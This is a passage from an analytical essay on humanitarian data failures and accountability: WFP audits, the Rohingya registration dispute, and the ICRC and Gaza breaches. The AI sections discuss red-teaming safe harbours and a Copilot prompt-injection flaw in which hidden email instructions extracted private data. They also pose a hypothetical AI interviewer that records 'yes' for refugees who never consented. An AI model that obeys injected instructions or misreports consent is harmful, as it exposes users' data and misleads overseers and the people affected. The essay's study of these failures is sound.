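Mautinoa's conduct is easier to criticise than its motive. It could have stopped once the password worked, without downloading anyone's records, and it didn't need to try other customers' systems. It could have told RedRose and CRS on the same day, which would have made a cover-up difficult and let RedRose warn every customer at once. Instead, Oxfam heard about the problem from RedRose, which had the most to lose, and the ICRC heard about it from Mautinoa, which had the most to gain. A rule about conduct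 would have covered all of this, and nobody would have had to guess Tan's intentions.

Nathaniel Raymond, Daniel Scarnecchia and Stuart Campo thought the argument between the two companies missed the larger failure. In an opinion piece that The Citizen reprinted as *Data breaches*, they pointed out that aid organisations had agreed minimum standards for water, shelter and nutrition but none for looking after digital data. That left each organisation to decide for itself how serious the warning was, which is roughly what the RedRose customers did.

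### The World Food Programme's published audit

Internal auditors meet much less suspicion than Mautinoa did, because finding weaknesses is their job. WFP's *Internal Audit of Beneficiary Management* (2017) examined how the agency handled information about the people it served, who numbered more than 82 million in 2016. The auditors did their fieldwork in August and September 2017, visiting Malawi, Sudan and Myanmar and reviewing three other operations from documents. Their overall rating was "partially satisfactory/major improvement needed", one step above the lowest.

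WFP had sensible rules but was not following them. *Audit Exposes UN Food Agency Poor Data-Handling* (2018), Above Whispers' repost of IRIN's coverage, reports that people had not given informed consent to the use of their data and that staff routinely copied files without encryption or a password. In more than one case, WFP and its partners collected details they had no legitimate reason to hold. One partner, for example, recorded people's religion. The auditors did not say where this happened, and WFP did not clarify. Religion was a key factor in the violence in Myanmar, one of the three countries the auditors had visited.

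The auditors also criticised SCOPE, the platform where WFP planned to keep records of everyone it helped. Some of its data was incomplete or wrong, and offices could not reliably correct errors, so a family's record might have stayed wrong even after a successful complaint.

Management accepted every recommendation. Its reply, *Management comments to the internal Audit of Beneficiary Management (AR/17/17)* (2018), promised to address them all by the end of November 2019, but conceded that WFP needed somebody to lead the work and had not yet decided who. WFP described the findings to IRIN as "challenges that should be expected" and said it would continue with SCOPE.

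Early in 2020, soon after the deadline, a reorganisation left SCOPE without any senior sponsor or committee, according to WFP's *Internal Audit of SCOPE* (2021). By November 2020 the system held almost 64 million identities. The auditors gave it the same rating as in 2017. They noted that most privacy impact assessments had taken place after SCOPE was already running in the country concerned, which confirmed earlier findings, including those of 2017. They also found that 41% of registrations in October 2020 had used an outdated version of the mobile app, and that some outdated versions lacked security fixes. In other recent reviews, the audit office had traced fraud and mass manipulation of beneficiary data to old versions of the same app.

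WFP set up a Global Privacy Office in May 2021, three and a half years after the first audit. The office gives advice but does not monitor whether anyone follows it. In 2023 the auditors looked at partner organisations and again found that privacy assessments were patchy. WFP's *Annual report of the Inspector General* (2026), which covers 2025, still lists privacy risk assessments for SCOPE among the things WFP needs to do. A restructuring in 2025 removed the regional staff who led on data protection.

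Publishing the audits gave donors and journalists a dated promise to check, and it let later auditors show that a problem was old. Without publication, few people outside WFP could have known that the agency had received the same advice about privacy assessments for eight years. But an audit could not put someone in charge of the work or fund it, and WFP's management was free to agree with every finding and then remove the people responsible from their posts in a reorganisation.

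Published audits are also selective. WFP's auditors reviewed SCOPE's technical controls in the same months of 2017, and the agency released only the executive summary of the *Internal Audit of SCOPE IT General and Application Controls* (2017). The summary discloses two high-risk findings about how users and their roles were managed but omits the details, which was reasonable because they might have helped an intruder. This second audit gave a better rating, "some improvement needed", because it looked mainly at the software and not at how country offices handled data. A donor who read only this audit would have been misled about how safe the data was.

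Publishing the audit also brought WFP bad publicity, which agencies that had never commissioned one avoided. Data protection officials at other aid agencies told IRIN that WFP's problems were not unique, and one was sure that other organisations, inside and outside the UN, would fail a similar audit. Some admired WFP for publishing.

Auditors can't warn about problems in offices they don't audit. After an 8.6% budget cut in 2025, WFP's inspector general froze 11 posts and dropped five planned assignments. Eighteen country offices had gone more than ten years without an audit. Warnings about such offices have to come from staff or outsiders, and may come very late. Access Now's *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked* (2026) says an independent expert reportedly alerted WFP to weaknesses two days before the 2026 Gaza breach.

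### Protection for staff who raise concerns

UN employees generally cannot sue their employer in a national court, for the same reason that refugees can't, so their protection depends on internal rules. Under the UN Secretariat's policy, set out in a 2017 bulletin from the Secretary-General, a staff member who suffers retaliation applies to the Ethics Office. If the office finds a credible case, it refers it to investigators. The organisation then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. WFP and UNHCR have comparable policies.

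This protection is strong on paper because it puts the burden of proof on the employer, but it is weaker for the kind of warning discussed here. The policy covers people who report misconduct or cooperate with an audit or investigation, and an insecure database may not involve misconduct by anyone. A clerk who reported one would have a stronger claim to protection if she could point to a rule that someone had broken, such as WFP's own ban on unencrypted copies, or if she told an auditor who asked. The policy protects staff who go to outsiders only in narrow circumstances, such as when there is a significant threat to public safety and internal channels have failed or would expose them to retaliation.

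The best-known whistleblower cases are discouraging. In 2014 Anders Kompass, a senior UN human rights official, gave French authorities an internal report on the sexual abuse of children by French soldiers in the Central African Republic. His superiors suspended him in 2015. A UN tribunal ordered them to lift the suspension, and investigators cleared him in January 2016, but he resigned later that year. James Wasserstrom, who reported suspected corruption in the UN mission in Kosovo, won a retaliation case before the UN's first-level tribunal but lost on appeal in 2014. The appeal judges held that staff could not challenge the Ethics Office's conclusions before the tribunals, because the office only made recommendations. Neither case involved data, and they don't show how often retaliation happens, because cases become famous when they go badly. But a junior employee deciding whether to report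 a shared password will have heard of cases like these, and probably not of warnings that managers quietly accepted.

General whistleblower laws often protect charity staff. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive expressly covers breaches of privacy and network security rules, and it protects volunteers, contractors and former employees as well as current staff. In the United States, federal law protects employees of organisations that receive federal grants if they report gross mismanagement of the grant or a substantial danger to public health or safety. A registration clerk at a small partner organisation in Sudan is the person most likely to see how staff actually handle the data, but she would normally have neither protection, and her contract may last only as long as the project.

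### Reporting flaws in AI models

Mautinoa's critics called its access unlawful, and they may have been right. But a careful researcher who read their replies would have learned that reporting a weakness could lead to a lawyer's letter. Many companies now offer software security researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against those who test within published rules and report privately first.

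Outside testers of AI models have had less protection. Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that terms of service written to stop misuse also deter honest testing, because testing a safeguard means trying to get round it. They asked developers to commit to not suing good-faith researchers or suspending their accounts. A follow-up by Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025), *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a standard form for flaw reports and a shared centre that would pass each report to every company affected. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for software flaws, published a safe-harbour text that AI companies can adopt for their own systems.

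A shared centre would address the confusion seen in the RedRose case, where customers heard from whichever company chose to tell them. AI has the same problem on a larger scale, because many organisations build on a few models and a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. A safe harbour with clear limits would have separated what Mautinoa did well from what it did badly. Trying the default password might have been allowed if CRS had authorised such tests, but downloading thousands of families' records almost certainly would not have been.

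However, an AI flaw is usually harder to prove than an open account. Suppose a researcher finds that an aid chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice to people who describe violence indirectly. The developer can answer, as RedRose did, that this was an isolated event. To show otherwise, the researcher would need to run the same kind of conversation hundreds of times and report how often the chatbot gave dangerous advice, but such heavy, repetitive use may get an account suspended. It is also harder to be sure that an AI flaw has been fixed. CRS reset its passwords over a holiday, but a developer who retrains a model has to test whether the flaw is gone and whether a new one has appeared.

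Developers have reasons to limit who tests their models and what testers can publish. They cannot easily tell a researcher from an attacker who claims to be one, and a published method for defeating a safeguard can help people misuse the model before anyone has repaired it. When OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for a prompt that would defeat GPT-5's biological safeguards, it admitted only vetted applicants and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Those restrictions seem right for instructions on making a pathogen, but they are poorly suited to a chatbot that misinforms refugees, because the charities using it need to know quickly and secrecy mostly protects the developer. In such cases, giving developers a fixed period to repair the fault before publication would meet most of their concerns.

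Employees of AI companies know about many flaws before outsiders can. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the press reported it. In June 2024 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking for anonymous channels for raising risks, and the freedom to raise them publicly if those channels fail. The letter accepted the companies' main argument for confidentiality, that they have trade secrets to protect.

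Recent laws protect some employees who give such warnings. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report dangers to the authorities or to their managers. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the act covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it mainly protects warnings about catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. An engineer who noticed that a scoring model was dropping widows from an aid list would have to rely on other employment law for protection. In Europe, whistleblower protection has applied since August 2026 to reports of any breach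 of the EU's AI Act, and these can include breaches by organisations that use a model but did not develop it.

Neither law is much help to an aid worker who sees a model fail in a camp outside Europe. She doesn't work for the developer, and if her employer is a UN agency, she still has to rely on the Ethics Office and show that what she reported was misconduct.

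## Investigating what happened and who should do it

After a failure affects people, someone has to establish how it happened, and the findings depend heavily on who investigates. The engineers who built a registration system can read its logs, but they may be investigating their own mistake. A journalist wouldn't have that conflict of interest, but also wouldn't have access to the logs.

Four kinds of investigator have examined failures in aid. Their usual strengths and weaknesses are as follows.

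| Investigator | Access to records | Independence | Power to publish | Contact with affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Full and immediate | Low, since it reports to the managers concerned | Only if management agrees | Easy to arrange, but people may fear for their aid |
| Inspector general or auditor | Wide inside the organisation, weaker over partners and governments | Partial, since the organisation often controls the budget | Often, but not for every kind of work | Usually brief |
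| Independent commission | Depends on its terms of reference | High once appointed | Usually agreed at the start | Good if it has time and interpreters |
| Human rights group or journalist | Only what people hand over | High | Full | Good, but with few people |

An internal team can investigate fastest and is often the only one able to stop a fault that is still doing damage. It can also be candid if its managers allow it. The ICRC, for example, published technical findings about the 2022 hack of its servers.

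Inspectors general and auditors are a step further away. UNHCR has its own Inspector General's Office and is audited by the UN's central oversight body, the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS). OIOS publishes its audits even when they are unflattering. Its *Audit of arrangements for fraud prevention, detection and response* (2026) found UNHCR's anti-fraud framework still "at an early stage of maturity". But UNHCR has some control over its auditors' funding and agenda. According to OIOS's *Internal audit in the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner* (2023), two of the 27 audit posts stayed vacant because UNHCR had restricted the funding. In the same period, OIOS dropped a planned audit of UNHCR's information technology strategy and governance and, at UNHCR's request, examined UNHCR's supply of IT equipment instead. UNHCR (2025) reported that the Inspector General's Office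 had to decide which of its work to protect after funding cuts.

Independent commissions are rarer, and they usually follow bad publicity. In September 2020 The New Humanitarian (formerly IRIN) and the Thomson Reuters Foundation reported that more than 50 women had accused aid workers of sexual abuse during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The World Health Organization (WHO) appointed a commission, which published a report a year later identifying 83 alleged abusers, 21 of whom had worked for WHO. The case did not involve technology, but it shows how journalists and commissions can complement each other. The journalists found women willing to talk, and the commission could establish who had employed the accused men.

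In the best-documented dispute over refugee data, only the outsiders' investigation became public.

### The Rohingya registration

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority whom Myanmar denies citizenship. By 2021 more than 800,000 of them had fled or been driven into Bangladesh. In November 2017 the two governments agreed on how to send refugees back: Bangladesh would submit their details, and Myanmar would decide who was eligible to return. Bangladesh had registered the refugees itself, but without enough detail about their families and home villages. It signed a data-sharing agreement with UNHCR in January 2018, and in June they began registering refugees jointly. Staff recorded fingerprints, iris scans, photographs and family details. Each refugee over 12 received a "Smart Card", which gave access to food, health care and other aid.

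By early 2021 Bangladesh had sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data for each person. Myanmar agreed to take back about 42,000 people. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had played no part in drawing up the lists. But it confirmed that from 2019 onwards the lists used data from the joint registration, in non-digital form such as images of thumbprints.

Between September 2020 and March 2021, Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and 20 aid workers, analysts, activists, journalists and lawyers who had seen or taken part in the registration. It published its findings in June 2021. All but one of the refugees said that nobody had mentioned sharing data with Myanmar when they registered, and three of these 23 heard about it only after handing over their data. The one man an officer did ask about it said he could not say no "because I needed the Smart Card".

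Another man learned from his receipt that his data could be shared with the Myanmar government. The receipt was only in English, and the box for sharing was marked "yes", though he said nobody had asked him. He was one of only three interviewees who could read English.

Twenty-one of the 24 later learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return, and they went into hiding in other camps. Bangladesh had put 12 of them on its lists in 2019, when those lists drew on UNHCR's data. The details of the other nine may have come from Bangladesh's own earlier registration. By the time Human Rights Watch published its findings, Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to return.

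UNHCR denied any wrongdoing. In its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021), it said that staff had asked every family, separately and expressly, whether Bangladesh could share their data with Myanmar. It said that staff had counselled refugees in their own languages and confirmed each family's consent at least twice before taking a signature, and that families who refused still received the same aid as everyone else. UNHCR also told Human Rights Watch that its monitoring had found no harm to any refugee, though it conceded that a more thorough explanation might have helped in some cases.

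The refugees said they had not signed any form at the registration desk, whereas UNHCR said it had collected signatures. The 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed were far from a random sample, since 21 of them were on the cleared list, which held only about 5% of the names Bangladesh submitted. If a random sample had given the same answers, it would imply that officers had failed to inform at least 79% of all refugees (the lower end of a 95% interval). These interviews are good evidence that the procedure failed for some people, but they cannot show how many.

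UNHCR was in a better position to answer that question. It said the vast majority of refugees had agreed, but did not say how many had refused. According to Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group*, a news report on the dispute, the joint process had registered 852,701 people. If Bangladesh's lists covered the same people and left out everyone who refused, at most about 23,000 people refused, or one in 37. This limit is rough because some of the names date from before the joint registration, so the two counts may not match exactly. That would be a remarkably low rate of refusal among people who had recently fled Myanmar's army, especially as some of these refugees had protested against this use of their data. Refusals may have gone unrecorded or may not have kept people off the lists.

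UNHCR's records could probably settle much of this. The receipt showed a yes or a no, so the registration system presumably stored an answer for each family. An investigator could count the refusals each registration officer recorded. An officer who entered "yes" for several thousand families in a row probably wasn't asking. The investigator could also draw 200 files at random, look for the signatures and interview those families.

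Part of the failure is clear even without further investigation. UNHCR staff told Human Rights Watch they had not discussed any specific risks with refugees before registering them. UNHCR's own guidance says consent requires a clear understanding of the consequences, so by that standard the refugees' consent was not fully informed.

### Tracing the causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes aviation's standard way of sorting the causes of an accident. The method starts with the unsafe act and works up through the conditions that made the act likely, the quality of supervision and the organisation's decisions. An investigator who stops at the act will usually recommend retraining someone, and the next person in the job will face the same conditions.

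In the Rohingya case, the act was ticking the box. The central dispute is whether officers often ticked "yes" without asking. The receipt, which Human Rights Watch examined, was only in English, which made such a mistake hard to discover. If staff had read the answer back to each family in Rohingya after printing the receipt, the family could have corrected any mistake on the spot.

The most important condition was that one interview served two purposes. Refugees came for a card they needed to get food, and UNHCR says officers used the same meeting to ask about Myanmar. UNHCR insists that refusing had no consequences, but the one interviewee who remembered the question believed otherwise. The agency's handbook on repatriation warns against linking registration with sign-up for return, because refugees may think they have to accept one to get the other. UNHCR replied that the rule covers registering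 people to go home, not checking whether they would be eligible. That reading may be correct, but the confusion the rule is meant to prevent can arise in both situations. Holding a second interview after refugees had their cards would have removed most of the pressure. This is probably the most useful lesson of the case, because a separate interview would have helped regardless of which side is right about the tick box.

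Refugees warned about the problem in time. In September 2018 a UNHCR registration officer said on a Rohingya radio programme that the card had no connection with repatriation. He said Bangladesh would give Myanmar some details of people's identities and origins, but did not mention eligibility checks, photographs or thumbprints. In November refugees protested, partly because they feared the data would help to force them back, and in a few cases camp authorities responded with violence. A UNHCR official then told Reuters that the exercise was "not linked to repatriation". UNHCR says Reuters quoted the official selectively, and that UNHCR staff always explained that Bangladesh might share data to check eligibility, which was separate from any actual return.

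The registration went ahead, but Bangladesh did not start using the joint data in its lists until 2019, so there was still time after the protests to ask families again or hold back their files. The protests were a warning about a near miss from the people with the most to lose.

UNHCR had signed the data-sharing agreement five months before it registered anyone. Its guidance page *Data protection impact assessment* requires the agency to assess the risks before it enters into a transfer arrangement that could endanger people's data. UNHCR acknowledged that it had not carried out a "full-fledged" assessment, but said it had done several smaller ones and written safeguards into the agreement. Human Rights Watch objected that these apparently did not take into account that Bangladesh had forced Rohingya back to Myanmar in the 1970s and again in the 1990s. Outsiders cannot judge the safeguards,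 because UNHCR said it could not release the agreement without Bangladesh's permission, and Bangladesh did not answer Human Rights Watch's request for a copy.

A full assessment might not have stopped the sharing. Bangladesh wanted the data for repatriation, and UNHCR had a serious reason to help. Most Rohingya have no papers showing they come from Myanmar, so a record of their former homes could one day support their right to return. But an assessor would have had to ask what might happen if Myanmar received the data while return was still unsafe. UNHCR could then have decided to collect the information but hold it until families asked for it to be used.

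### Whether anyone investigated

In April 2021, before publishing its findings, Human Rights Watch asked UNHCR to investigate how the data had been collected. There is no public sign that UNHCR did so, or that any independent inquiry followed. UNHCR (2018) had published an independent evaluation of its emergency response in Bangladesh, but that was two and a half years before these findings.

OIOS came closest, with an audit and a review that it completed on 19 December 2022. *Audit of operations in Bangladesh* (2022) made ten recommendations. In its annual summary, OIOS mentions the audit in connection with schooling, sexual and gender-based violence, staffing and funding, but not data sharing. The review, which UNHCR had requested, covered data protection across the agency and suggested seven actions. Because it was advice and not an audit, OIOS neither published the results nor checked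 whether UNHCR acted on them. UNHCR issued its new general policy on personal data the day after OIOS completed the review, so the advice may well have shaped the policy, but the public cannot tell whether the reviewers looked at Bangladesh.

OIOS's *Audit of the operations in Bangladesh* (2025) made eight more recommendations. In IPS's *Where did the Billion Dollar Funding for Rohingya Refugees Go?* (2026), the Rohingya journalist Mohammed Zonaid describes findings about spending, such as a $1.5 million hospital that stood unused, and calls for independent audit committees that would include Rohingya from the diaspora. OIOS has also audited UNHCR's use of its global registration system (OIOS, 2025), so its auditors can examine registration as well as spending. To find out what refugees understood in 2018, however, auditors would have to interview refugees as well as inspect systems and accounts.

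The lack of an accepted account still causes trouble. The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) reports that 300 to 400 families lost their food aid after refusing to give fingerprints and iris scans in a later exercise. They refused partly because they feared their data might reach Myanmar. They complained to four UN special rapporteurs (independent human rights experts) and asked for an independent review. Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugee families off food aid list* reports that UNHCR had examined the objections itself and found no grounds for treating these families differently.

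In the same article, UNHCR says that it does not share Rohingya refugees' biometric data with Myanmar. This is compatible with what it told Human Rights Watch in 2021, because Bangladesh sent the thumbprint images. But a refugee deciding whether to give her fingerprints would need to know both facts. UNHCR (2026) reports that more recent arrivals got access to food and cooking gas through cards issued after biometric enrolment, so aid and data collection remain closely tied.

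### Records an AI investigator needs

The Rohingya dispute was about consent and did not involve AI. It has lasted partly because nobody recorded what officers said at the desk. An AI system could leave better evidence, if somebody keeps it.

Ezell and colleagues set out what an investigator would need after an incident involving an AI agent. Activity logs record everything that went into the system and came out of it, including any intermediate reasoning the model wrote down. System documentation describes how developers trained and configured the agent and what they changed between versions. The investigator also needs details of the agent's tools, such as a browser or a database, and of any errors they produced. These records help separate three kinds of cause: faults in the system, problems in its surroundings, and errors in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted.

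Suppose an agency used an AI agent to interview refugees in the Rohingya language and fill in the registration form, and the agent marked "yes" for people who had never agreed. The developer might have instructed it to leave no field blank. That would be a fault in the system, and the investigator would find it in the agent's standing instructions and the record of changes to them. Or a separate translation tool might have turned "not now" into "yes", and the investigator would find the mistake in the tool's output for that conversation. Or the agent might have received an accurate translation and treated silence as agreement. The investigator might see this in the agent's written reasoning, though Ezell and colleagues caution that such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. To test any of these explanations, the investigator would want to rerun the interview on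 the same version of the model with the same settings.

Without such records, outsiders can only partly explain an incident. In 2025 researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract private data by hiding instructions in an email. Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues could list plausible causes from the public advisories, but they could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's or had distinguished them and followed them anyway. They also could not judge whether the fix was adequate.

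Logs may also be deleted before an investigation begins. Human Rights Watch began its interviews more than two years after the joint registration started. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs for longer where harm is more likely or more severe, and extending the period when an investigation needs it.

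Storing logs for longer is dangerous in aid work, because a persecuting government would want the transcript of a refugee's interview. As a compromise, the agency could keep full, encrypted logs for a random sample of interviews, and only the decision, date and software version for the rest. The sample would be enough to reveal a pattern of false answers, but not to resolve most individual complaints.

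### How AI companies respond when incidents become public

Public databases cannot make up for the missing records. The AI Incident Database has tried to collect official explanations from the companies involved, following the model of disclosure in cybersecurity. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025, with 4,743 related reports. Only 48 incidents had a report the editors had tagged as a response. Among new incidents since the tagging began in 2023, 5.8% had one.

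Even these figures overstate how often developers and deployers responded. Only five of the 163 tagged reports were official responses from a developer or deployer. Most of the others recorded a spokesperson's answer to a journalist, or reactions from parents, legislators and other people who were not responsible for the incident. In the five official responses, the companies promised improvement but did not explain what they had learned. UNHCR's replies on the Rohingya were unusually full by comparison, because it answered detailed questions in writing and conceded some factual points.

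Richards and colleagues also found tentative evidence that harmed organisations get fuller responses than harmed individuals. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay sent racist messages to users in 2016, the company published a blog post. When it later harmed another organisation, it opened a formal inquiry within a month. This comparison rests on very few cases, and the two incidents differed in more than who was harmed. The idea is still plausible, because an organisation that has lost money or reputation has lawyers and a press office, which most people in an aid database lack.

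The database depends on press coverage, almost all of it in English, so these figures describe incidents that somebody found newsworthy. They do not show how often companies explain failures that attract no attention, though it would be surprising if companies explained those more often.

### A standing investigator

After a commercial aviation accident, investigators independent of the airline explain what happened. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil air accident, and it can demand records, examine wreckage and publish its conclusions. Manufacturers contribute expertise but do not write the findings. The purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents, and American law keeps the board's conclusions about cause out of lawsuits for damages.

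This approach has already worked for AI at least once. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the board investigated. The researcher Carl Macrae used the public reports to identify 24 sources of risk, many of them organisational or cultural. Richards and colleagues note that the case was unusual because official investigators had published so much, and that most incidents in the database have nothing comparable.

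Cost is a fair objection to creating a similar body for aid or AI. The transport board has about 400 staff and spends roughly $140 million a year. A smaller organisation could still do useful work. OIOS had $5.2 million to audit UNHCR in 2023, about 0.1% of what UNHCR's field operations had spent the year before. But the same amount would pay for a year of food aid for about 62,000 Rohingya refugees at $7 a month, the rate most of them now receive, according to IPS. An investigator on that budget would have to pick a few cases each year, preferably those with many people exposed or a system that several agencies use.

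Confidentiality is easier to manage, because investigators can read refugees' files and commercial secrets under strict rules and publish a report that contains neither. It is harder when a government is involved, as Bangladesh's was, because an investigator might be able to read the data-sharing agreement but not quote it.

Immunity is the largest obstacle to investigating aid failures, because a national investigator could not force a UN agency to open its records. The UN's member states could create an investigator for the whole system, as they created OIOS, and give it a budget that the agencies it investigates do not control. Donors could also make cooperation with it a condition of funding. Neither step would give the investigator power over Bangladesh or Myanmar, so it still could not investigate some causes.

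AI companies have no such immunity, and a parliament could require them to preserve logs and hand them over, so the aviation model should be easier to apply to them than to the UN. But the UN's archives are inviolable even when a vendor holds them, so an investigator with full powers over an AI developer might still be unable to get the logs of a chatbot that the developer ran for UNHCR. An agency could avoid this by agreeing in its vendor contract, before any incident, to release those logs to a named investigator.

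## Telling the people affected and the public

People in danger need to be told before an investigation finishes. Notification means telling the people harmed or put at risk, so that they can protect themselves. Disclosure means telling the public, funders or authorities, so that they can judge what the organisation did. One press release sometimes does both, but an organisation can also tell the public within a day and still be looking for the people affected months later.

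Three computer break-ins can be compared, though none involved AI. In two, the intruders reached records of people who depend on aid: the ICRC's files on families looking for missing relatives, and WFP's register of households in Gaza. The third, at the UN's offices in Geneva and Vienna, mainly concerned data about UN staff.

| | ICRC | WFP in Gaza | UN in Geneva and Vienna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 9 November 2021 | 14 May 2026 | July 2019 |
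| Organisation knew | 18 January 2022 | 15 or 16 May 2026, according to press reports | By 30 August 2019 |
| Public knew | 19 January 2022 | 31 May 2026 | January 2020, through a leak |
| Delay between the two | 1 day | About 15 days | About 5 months |
| People concerned | More than 515,000 | About 600,000 households | Unknown; the two offices had about 4,000 staff |
| How they heard | Phone, letter, visit, hotline, public announcement | Telegram message | Mostly from the press |

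### The Red Cross breach

The ICRC and the national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies run Restoring Family Links, a service that searches for people missing in wars, disasters and migration. Its servers held names, locations and contact details from at least 60 national societies, and some of the people listed were in detention. In January 2022 a security company working for the ICRC noticed an anomaly on these servers. The ICRC confirmed the break-in on 18 January, took the servers offline and announced the break-in publicly the next day in *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022).

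That first announcement mistakenly said the attackers had targeted a Swiss company that stored the ICRC's data, when they had targeted the ICRC's own servers. The ICRC later corrected the text and added a note explaining the change. The error was easy to correct and did not change what affected people needed to know, though managers often fear this kind of mistake when urged to announce early.

The ICRC then published far more than most organisations do after a breach. In a page of questions and answers, ICRC (2022) explained that the hackers entered through a known flaw in a log-in module. A fix had been available since September 2021, according to PortSwigger, a web security company, and the ICRC admitted that it "did not apply this patch in time". Once inside, the hackers posed as legitimate users and administrators, so encrypting the data did not protect it. The ICRC said it had to presume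 that they copied everything, although it knew of no attempt to publish or sell the data.

A month after the discovery, the ICRC's director-general, Mardini, apologised in an open letter, *ICRC cyber-attack*. He called sharing such information "not a comfortable exercise" but thought that the ICRC could learn only by being open. The letter was less candid than the question-and-answer page. Mardini wrote that the hackers had used a vulnerability that none of the ICRC's defences detected, but he did not mention that the ICRC could have patched it weeks earlier. The attack was skilled, since the attackers had written code that would run only on the ICRC's servers, but someone who read only the letter might wrongly conclude that nobody could have prevented it.

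The ICRC also said it had found the intruders within 70 days, compared with an average of 212 days in an IBM survey of data breaches. The comparison is accurate but not very reassuring, because 70 days is long enough to copy a database, and these records concerned prisoners and missing people.

The ICRC would not give further details of who the affected people were or where they came from, because it did not think this was in their interest. That seems right, because announcing that the files covered detainees from a particular country would have told that country's government what to look for. The ICRC also kept its system designs secret, which is normal practice. It refused to speculate about who was responsible, and offered to talk with them confidentially.

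Notifying the people in the files took much longer than telling the public. The ICRC and the national societies used phone calls, hotlines, letters and public announcements, and sometimes sent teams to remote communities. They handled each case according to an individual risk assessment. In June 2022, five months after the discovery, they were still working through the cases, and the ICRC did not say how many people it had reached.

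The number of people affected helps explain this delay. If one employee could trace, assess and inform 20 people a day, reaching all 515,000 would take almost 26,000 working days, or about a year for two full-time employees in each of the 60 societies. The rate is a guess, and a trip to a remote village would take far longer than a phone call. Many people in the ICRC's files therefore probably waited longer for a personal message than people in Gaza did. The ICRC was faster to make the breach public, which gave anyone who followed the news and worried about their data a reason to call.

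### The Gaza breach

Palestinians in Gaza use WFP's Self-Registration Application to sign up for food and cash. The app requires an ID number and asks for a phone number, relatives' names and ID numbers, details of pregnancies and disabilities, the family's current location and how often it has moved. Antoniuk's *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients* reports that the intruders reached names, ID numbers, phone numbers and location details, including people's neighbourhoods. WFP told people this in a Telegram message on 31 May 2026, 17 days after the break-in. It said it had suspended the app while it investigated and improved security.

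According to ThreatCluster, a site that collects cybersecurity news, WFP used the notice to warn people to "be wary of anyone claiming to represent the World Food Programme" and asking for information or money. The notice did not include the number of people affected. WFP told The New Humanitarian that about 600,000 households were affected, so a family in Gaza could learn the scale of the breach only from the press.

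The number of people affected is still unclear. Access Now and the groups that signed its statement think the 600,000 households probably include millions of people. WFP says that more than 2 million people have registered through the app. If the 600,000 households include all of them, the average household has between three and four people. That would be a low average for Gaza, so the breach may well have covered nearly everyone who had registered.

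Critics have focused on what WFP knew beforehand. Access Now, citing The New Humanitarian, says that the independent expert's warning, two days before the breach, went up to headquarters and that staff were then told the problem had been solved. The intruders reportedly got in on the day of that internal escalation, and nobody noticed for another day or two. *The World Food Programme Must Ensure the Protection of the Palestinian Data* (2026), a statement by the Palestinian digital-rights group 7amleh, says WFP's own staff had reportedly flagged the weakness. Both accounts could be true if the expert told staff and they passed the warning on. Both groups relied on press reports, and only WFP's internal messages could show who warned whom.

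WFP told The New Humanitarian that it had acted immediately to shut down the platform and contain the intrusion, and that it was not aware of any "misuse or exploitation" of the data. WFP's not being aware of misuse is weak evidence that people were safe, because it has few ways of finding out. Someone who used the list to locate a person would not report it, and the person might never know how they had been found. Access Now cites reporting that by 31 May WFP had not assessed the risks to people in Gaza.

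Those risks depend on who has the data, and nobody has publicly identified the attackers. Location data is especially sensitive in Gaza, according to 7amleh, because Israel has since 2025 required aid organisations to hand over personal data on people connected with aid work there as a condition of operating. Médecins Sans Frontières and Oxfam refused to provide this data, the same kind the attackers obtained, arguing that giving it to a party to the conflict would endanger lives.

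7amleh made six demands. It wanted WFP to:

- publish the timeline of the attack and explain what "location data" meant;
- commission an independent investigation that included Palestinian civil society;
- publish a risk assessment with concrete measures to protect people;
- collect less data;
- guarantee that no party to the conflict would receive the data;
- report any failures to its Executive Board and donors.

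Access Now and its co-signatories asked for many of the same things. They also wanted WFP to keep the app offline until it had assessed the risks in Gaza specifically. Displaced families used the app to report where they had moved, and they couldn't do so while it was offline. The groups recognised the problem and asked that new safeguards not delay essential aid. To meet both requests, WFP would need another way to register people, such as staff with paper forms.

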